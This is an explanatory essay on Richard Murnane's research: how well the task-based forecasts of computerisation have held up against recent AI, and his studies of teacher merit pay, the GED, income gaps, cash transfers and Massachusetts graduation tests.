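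The claim about novel problems has fared worst. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new ones every year. By November 2026 AI had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Mathematics has the advantage that a computer can check a proof, whereas a manager deciding how to handle a talented but disruptive employee may never find out whether she was right. Even so, it is hard to deny that finding those proofs counts as expert thinking.

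### Towels and apples

The list has held up best for physical work. In their book and again in 2013, Levy and Murnane used the example of crossing a crowded room to pick an apple from a bowl, which a small child can do but a robot could not. That year, a robot could still take up to 20 minutes to fold one towel, according to Education Week (2013).

Robots have improved a great deal since. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hadn't been trained in. But it made mistakes, and people still do nearly all paid cleaning.

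The economists expected computers to have little effect on cleaners' work and to make problem-solvers more valuable, but machines could do much of the problem-solving before they could do the cleaning.

### Unemployment or education?

The forecast of no mass unemployment held for at least twelve years. American unemployment was above 7 percent when *Dancing with Robots* came out and a little over 4 percent in the summer of 2025.

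Levy and Murnane's remedy looks less secure because AI now competes with educated workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) examined American payroll records from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to the middle of 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. Software developers were among the worst affected. They compared workers within the same firms, so the decline cannot be explained by some firms doing badly. However, the figures cover less than three years, and technology companies had hired heavily just before that period.

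Schooling still matters. Levy and Murnane wanted children to read critically, explain their reasoning and learn new things efficiently, and people probably need all of these skills to judge a machine's answer. But they argued for these skills partly because they expected them to stay scarce, since computers lacked them, and that reason is now weaker.

### Can one still go task by task?

An error in the list of tasks computers cannot do doesn't necessarily make the method behind it wrong. Murnane and his co-authors asked whether a machine could do each task in a job, and economists still ask this. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation, while researchers in Mannheim put the share of jobs at 9 percent and the OECD put it at 14 percent. The estimates differ so much partly because the Mannheim team used workers' own reports of their tasks,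 and people with the same job title do different things. The Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* traces all these studies to the 2003 article's intuition that one can infer the future of work by observing what computers do, and it defends that intuition.

A more serious problem is that machines now learn rules nobody can state. In 2003 an economist could predict whether a computer could do a clerk's task by asking her to explain how she did it. If she could explain it, the task was routine. Karen Levy (2021), a sociologist who studies truckers, pointed out that such an explanation matters much less for a machine that learns. Learning systems can negotiate traffic or respond to conversational cues without anyone first defining the task.

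*Dancing with Robots* had already allowed for this by accepting inductive rules, so driving meets the processing condition once somebody has trained a good enough model. But this makes the framework much less useful for prediction, because the only way to find out whether a suitable inductive rule exists is to try to train one. The processing condition then comes close to meaning that computers can do whatever they have learned to do.

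The information condition has held up better. It concerns whether a machine can get the data it needs, which may explain why computers could handle language before they could do laundry. The internet holds a vast amount of text but very little information about how hard to grip a wet towel.

A computer may also be able to do a task only some of the time. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a system that learned in simulation by driving among copies of itself. Its designers gave it no rule about yielding to pedestrians and no reward for how it treated them. It still yielded to 85 percent of those who were walking and 39 percent of those who were waiting, which is not reliable enough to depend on at a crossing.

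### Autor turns to expertise

David Autor has done the most to revise the argument, though his paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) still largely defended it. He thought journalists exaggerated how far machines would replace people, and called the obstacles to automating judgment and common sense "immense". But he saw two ways round them, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarised. Engineers could simplify the surroundings until an inflexible machine could work in them, or build machines that infer our unspoken rules from examples.

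By 2022 Autor was calling the latest period one of uncertainty about AI, and he treated the task model as one stage in economists' thinking about technology and inequality. In a 2024 essay, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, he wrote that traditional software followed explicit procedures faultlessly but failed at anything that required tacit knowledge, while AI picks up tacit knowledge but can be unreliable with plain facts. He hoped AI would let people with less formal training do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other expensive experts.

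A study of customer support provides some evidence for that hope. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies, using a model trained partly on the company's own conversations. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The tool seems to have passed on what the best agents knew but had never written down.

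In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson argued that a machine's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes rather than how many. If it takes the easy part of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls if it takes the difficult part, because more people can then do the job. Computers did the routine arithmetic for accounting clerks, who became fewer and better paid. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across American occupations over four decades. It accounts for why pay often rose in occupations where computers took over routine work, which the 2003 model explains poorly.

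Autor applied this to AI in *David Autor on the Labor Market* (Social Science Bites, 2025). Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but the controllers work with far more technology and earn about five times as much, so exposure to a technology is not in itself a threat. He thought AI did threaten translators, illustrators and some programmers, because it makes their most expert tasks cheap, while a builder who hates paperwork stands to gain. Autor still divides jobs into tasks, as he did with Levy and Murnane, but his argument no longer depends on a list of tasks that machines will never do.

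### "All pre-AI"

Murnane has been much briefer. In his October 2025 interview with Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section, Ashenfelter brought up AI and asked him what he had learned about the skills that schools should teach. Murnane replied that reading and arithmetic had mattered more to employers in the 1990s than in the 1970s, "but of course, that's all pre-AI." He then moved on to teamwork and the story of Honda's hiring without saying what AI had changed, and he made no other remark about AI in the interview.

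## What did he find about teachers, credentials and family income?

Before, during and after his work on computers with Levy and Autor, Murnane studied how schools and governments might give more young people the skills that employers pay for. As part of that work, he has argued since the 1980s against the usual way of paying good teachers more.

### Why merit pay rarely lasts

American school districts generally pay teachers according to their years of service and degrees. Under merit pay, a district pays more to the teachers it judges to be better. Murnane had found enormous differences between teachers in New Haven, which gave him a possible reason to favour merit pay.

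In a 1986 article, *Merit Pay and the Evaluation Problem*, Murnane and David Cohen, a scholar of education policy, described the problems with merit pay for teachers. A district can tie pay to test scores, much as a factory pays by the piece, but teachers then have a reason to concentrate on the tested subjects and on the children whose scores are easiest to raise. Alternatively, the principal can watch lessons and decide who deserves a bonus, but a teacher who misses out will ask why her colleague got the money and what she must do to get it next year. A sales manager could point to sales figures, but a principal usually has no convincing answer, because nobody knows a way of teaching that works with every class. A teacher who feels cheated may then stop bringing her problems to the principal or sharing ideas with her colleagues.

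Murnane and Cohen also looked at six districts where merit pay had lasted at least five years. These districts tended to pay well already. They kept the bonuses small, spread them widely or paid them for extra work, and didn't draw attention to who received them. The plans lasted largely because the districts had given up on rewarding the best teaching. Murnane told Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section in 2025 that thousands of districts had tried merit pay over a century and virtually none had kept it.

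He also expects teachers whose pay depends on scores to lobby to have some children placed in their classes and others kept out. They would have good reason to, since Scott Carrell, Mark Hoekstra and Elira Kuka found in 2018 that one disruptive child in a primary-school class of 25 lowered the other children's earnings in their mid-twenties by about 3 percent.

Eric Hanushek, whose 1971 article inspired the New Haven study, has disagreed with Murnane about merit pay for forty years, though both start from the same differences between teachers. In 2011 he estimated that in one year a teacher well above average (by one standard deviation) adds more than $400,000 to the combined future earnings of a class of 20. On the usual pay scale, she earns no more than a weak colleague with the same degrees and experience. Hanushek mainly hopes that better pay will keep strong teachers and that weak ones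 will leave. He cares less about whether bonuses make anyone work harder.

Experiments mostly suggest that bonuses don't improve the teaching of people already in the job. In Nashville, Matthew Springer and colleagues offered a randomly chosen half of about 300 mathematics teachers bonuses of up to $15,000 a year for three years. Overall, their pupils learned no more than the other teachers' pupils. Lam Pham, Tuan Nguyen and Springer pooled the research on merit pay in 2021 and found a very small average gain of about 0.04 standard deviations. Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues found that the tougher teacher evaluations most states adopted after 2009 had, on average, no effect on achievement.

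Hanushek's best evidence comes from Dallas, which replaced its salary scale in 2015 with pay based on lesson observations, pupils' results and pupils' opinions. He and his colleagues compared Dallas with a weighted average of similar Texas districts. By 2019, its mathematics scores had risen about 0.2 standard deviations relative to those districts, and its reading scores about half as much. Dallas also paid its most effective teachers extra to move to its weakest schools. Scores at those schools rose sharply, but when the district withdrew most of the extra money, many of those teachers left and scores fell again.

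Dallas also changed how it evaluated principals, so the improvement can't be attributed to pay alone. Dallas is still a serious counterexample to Murnane's view that a large district can't judge teachers well enough to pay them by results. The two men may not disagree much about using money to attract teachers to difficult schools. Jennifer Steele, Murnane and Willett studied a California programme that offered academically talented new teachers $20,000 to work in low-performing schools for four years. They reported in 2010 that it raised recipients' chances of starting in such a school by 28 percentage points.

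### What is a GED worth?

In the 1990s more than a million young Americans dropped out of high school each year, and about a third of them eventually earned a GED by passing a set of tests. GED holders earned more than other dropouts, but they had also stayed in school longer and had better skills to begin with. Economists wanted to know whether the GED itself raised pay. Employers who can't easily judge an applicant's ability might treat the certificate as evidence of it, which economists call a signal.

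To measure the GED's value as a signal to employers, Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) needed people with the same skills, only some of whom had the certificate. In *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, they found them by comparing states with different pass marks. In 1990 a candidate who averaged 46 on the five tests, with a lowest score of 37, passed in Arizona but failed in New York, which required at least 40 on every test.

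The researchers obtained 1995 earnings records for about 80,000 people who had taken the tests in 1990, when they were 16 to 21. Wages might differ between states for other reasons, so they also compared people who had scored high enough to pass in either group of states. Any pay gap between those people couldn't come from the GED, because they all had one. Subtracting this gap from the gap between low scorers leaves the effect of the certificate, a method known as difference-in-differences. These are the average earnings of white dropouts in one of their three comparisons:

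| Score in 1990 | States with the lower standard | New York and Florida | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a GED only under the lower standard | $9,628 | $7,849 | $1,779 |
| Enough for a GED under either | $9,981 | $9,676 | $305 |

Before rounding, the difference between the two gaps is $1,473 a year, or about 19 percent of what the low scorers without a GED earned. A second comparison, with other low-standard states, gave $1,531. A third gave $907, or about 10 percent, which the researchers thought was too low because some people in its comparison group had probably passed the GED later. The benefit took time to appear, and in the comparison shown here, GED holders earned less than similar people without one for the first two years.

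None of the three comparisons showed a significant effect for minority dropouts, whom the researchers couldn't divide into smaller groups with the data they had. Prison may be part of the reason. In Florida in 1995, about 17 percent of the young minority men who earned a GED did so in prison, compared with 4 percent of their white counterparts. Employers may also have discounted a GED earned through a government training program. Tyler and colleagues couldn't test either explanation properly.

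Later research has been less favourable. Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, studied a 1997 rise in the Texas pass mark and found no positive effect on earnings, though they suspected that the certificate had lost value in Texas because it had been easy to get for so long. Christopher Jepsen, Peter Mueser and Kenneth Troske pointed out in 2016 that people who fail can try again. Those who end up without a GED therefore include many who gave up, and employers may pay them less because they did. After allowing for retakes in Missouri, they found no gain in earnings from the GED.

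This problem probably affects the 2000 study too. Its New York and Florida records left out people who failed and later passed, so the comparison group may have had too few persistent people. The third comparison didn't use those two states, and it produced the smallest estimate. Heller's *High School Equivalency Credentialing and Post-Secondary Success* (2025) examined 102,000 people who took newer versions of the tests, but its estimates of the GED's effect on college were inconclusive. The gain of 10 to 19 percent now looks more like an upper limit than a settled figure.

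### *Methods Matter*

Murnane and Willett taught their students to look for comparisons of this kind. They started their joint course around the mid-1990s, when they noticed that their doctoral students weren't using new methods for telling causes from correlations. The textbook that came out of the course, *Methods Matter* (2011), took them six or seven years. They wrote it because existing textbooks were too technical or had little to do with education.

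Their basic advice is to find something that changed people's circumstances without their choosing it. A lottery is ideal, but a rule, such as a state's pass mark, may work almost as well if people can't easily get round it.

In the GED study, the researchers checked two other explanations for their results. Ambitious dropouts might have moved to states with easier standards, but a national survey showed no sign of this. Able candidates in those states might also have done just enough to pass, which would raise the average pay of low scorers there and inflate the estimate. Adjusting for this under the most pessimistic assumption the researchers tried cut the first estimate from $1,473 to $612.

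### Rich and poor children

With Greg Duncan, Murnane edited *Whither Opportunity?* (2011), a large collection of research on how growing income inequality had affected American children. In a chapter on test scores, the sociologist Sean Reardon reported that low-income adolescents in the late 1960s trailed better-off ones in reading by four-fifths of a standard deviation. Duncan and Murnane equate this to about 80 points on a test like the SAT, the American college-entrance exam. Forty years later, the gap had grown to nearly 125 points.

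Parents' spending may be part of the explanation. In 1972–73 the richest fifth of families spent $3,536 a year per child on enrichment such as books, computers and summer camps, and the poorest fifth spent $835. By 2005–06 the figures were $8,872 and $1,315, all in 2008 dollars, according to slides from APPAM (2015), an association of policy researchers. Schools had also become more unequal. A poor child was two to four times as likely as an affluent one to have classmates with low skills and behaviour problems, according to the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation.

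Hanushek disagrees here too. He and his colleagues used tests designed to stay comparable over time and found that the gap between children from more and less advantaged homes had hardly changed in about fifty years. They measured advantage mainly by parents' education and possessions in the home, while Reardon used income, so they could both be right. Neither side doubts that the gap is large. Duncan told New Hampshire Public Radio that children from the richest fifth of families start kindergarten more than a year's learning ahead of those from the poorest fifth.

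In *Restoring Opportunity* (2014), Duncan and Murnane looked for schools that had narrowed the gap between rich and poor children. They described Boston's public preschools, a charter school run by the University of Chicago, and the small high schools that New York City opened in poor districts after 2002. All three gave teachers extensive help and held them to high standards. The New York evidence is especially strong because popular schools admitted pupils partly by lottery. MDRC, a research organisation on whose board Murnane sat from 1991 to 2025, found that winning a place raised graduation rates by about nine percentage points. In Boston, early studies found substantial gains at the start of kindergarten, but a later lottery study by Christina Weiland and colleagues found no lasting advantage in third-grade scores.

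### Does schooling matter more than money?

In the Princeton interview, Murnane said that good education was "even more important than families having money" for moving up in the world. His evidence was Baby's First Years, a trial that Duncan helps to run. The trial recruited 1,000 poor mothers in maternity wards and randomly assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and the rest $20, to spend as they liked (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children’s Development*).

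When the children were four, the two groups did not differ significantly in language, self-control, behaviour or the main measure of brain activity. The mothers who received more had spent more money on books and toys and more time reading to their children, but they were no less stressed. Based on earlier studies, the researchers had expected an effect of at least 0.2 standard deviations, and their sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting one.

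This is strong evidence that a few thousand dollars a year doesn't quickly change a small child's development, at least when a pandemic and large government payments occur during the trial. But the trial compared larger cash payments with smaller ones and didn't give any family better schooling, so it can't show that schooling matters more. The larger payments came to 18 percent of the average mother's income, far less than the income gap between poor and rich families. Effects might also appear later. The payments continued until the children were about six, but as of June 2026, Baby's First Years' *Publications, by date of publication* listed no results on child development at that age.

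Other research suggests that money does help older children. Jacob Bastian and Katherine Michelmore found that each extra $1,000 of tax credit available to a family when a child was 13 to 18 raised the child's earnings in early adulthood by about 2 percent. But parents must work to receive that credit, so the cash may not be the only cause.

Murnane's recent work better supports the other half of his claim. In *Understanding High Schools' Effects on Longer-Term Outcomes* (Mbekeani, Papay and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors followed Massachusetts pupils who entered ninth grade between 2002 and 2006. They compared pupils with similar earlier scores, backgrounds and survey answers who went to different high schools, and ranked the schools by how well those pupils later did. At age 30, pupils from a school ranked above 80 percent of the others earned 25 percent more, or about $10,500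 a year, than similar pupils from a school ranked above only 20 percent. For low-income pupils, the difference was 35 percent.

In 2009 Murnane was puzzled that studies found so little difference between schools. This may be because they mostly looked at test scores. In the new study, a school that was one standard deviation better at raising tenth-grade scores raised later earnings by only about 1.5 percent, so even a very good school by that measure would account for a small part of the 25 percent. Much of what a good high school does for its pupils seems not to appear in their scores, which also strengthens his case against paying teachers by test results.

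Families choose where to live, and the comparison can't rule out every difference between those who end up at good and bad schools. Some of a school's effect also comes from its other pupils, and families with more money can gain access to them by buying a more expensive house. Murnane counts education outside school, such as the summer camps and computers in *Whither Opportunity?*, as part of education, but rich parents pay for much of that too. He may be right that schooling has more effect than cash, but nobody has yet compared the results of spending the same amount on each.

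### One mark short in Massachusetts

From the class of 2003, Massachusetts teenagers had to pass tenth-grade tests in English and mathematics to receive a high-school diploma. Murnane, Willett and John Papay, an economist of education now at Brown University, used regression discontinuity to find out what failing did to them. One pupil passes by a single mark and another fails by one. They have nearly the same skills, so if they later do very differently, the result of the test is probably the reason. In its simplest form the equation is:

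Y = α + τP + f(S) + e

Y is the outcome, such as whether the pupil graduates. S is the score, measured from the pass mark, and the smooth curve f(S) accounts for better pupils being more likely to graduate anyway. P is 1 for pupils who passed and 0 for those who failed, so τ is the jump in the outcome at the pass mark. The constant α sets the starting level, and e is everything else. The researchers used each pupil's first attempt, which avoids the retaking problem in the GED research.

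In their 2010 article, they found that barely failing the mathematics test lowered low-income city pupils' chance of graduating on time by 8 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on better-off city pupils or suburban pupils. The poorer city pupils were as likely to retake the test as suburban pupils with similar scores, but much less likely to pass it the second time. So they hadn't simply given up, and their schools may not have taught them what they still needed to learn.

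Papay, Ann Mantil and Murnane followed pupils further in 2022 and found that the pattern reversed at college. Among higher-income pupils, barely passing mathematics didn't affect high-school graduation, but it raised the chance of completing a four-year degree by about 2 percentage points. Only 13 percent of those near the pass mark earned one. Pupils learned nothing new about their ability from a single mark, but it may have changed how they or their schools saw their prospects.

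Massachusetts added a science test for the class of 2010. Mantil, Papay, Preeya Mbekeani and Murnane studied the results in a 2025 article. Again, pupils who barely passed were more likely to graduate than those who barely failed. Scores had improved in every group, but failures had become more unevenly distributed among them. Pupils still learning English made up less than a tenth of those tested but about half of those who never passed.

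In November 2024, 59 percent of Massachusetts voters voted to abolish the graduation requirement. Students still take the tests, but to earn a diploma they must now complete coursework that their district certifies as meeting the state's standards. In December 2025, a council set up by Governor Maura Healey proposed new statewide requirements, including end-of-course tests and a portfolio or final project.

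Murnane's studies show that narrowly failing hurt some pupils, and abolishing the requirement should spare others that harm. But the studies couldn't have settled the vote, because they compared pupils on either side of the pass mark, all of whom faced the requirement. That comparison can't show whether the requirement made pupils study harder or their schools teach better.

In a 2024 study, he examined whether the state's community-college students were moving into better-paid fields, since a place at college may be worth little if it leads to poorly paid work. His latest project is about newcomers, pupils who are still learning English and are in their first year at an American school. In 2023–24 they made up one in 12 new high-school pupils in Massachusetts and one in six in the cities, according to *Land of Opportunity?*, an Annenberg Institute report he co-wrote. Half were 16 or older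 when they arrived, and many had to work.

Only 6 percent of immigrant high schoolers who arrived with little English and graduated were proficient in English by graduation, according to Brown University's *Researchers from Brown examine academic success for new immigrant high schoolers* (2026). Newcomers also seem to have had less access to demanding courses and vocational programmes. Some districts have arranged schooling around older pupils' jobs and family duties, but each district decides for itself, and many have struggled to find qualified staff.
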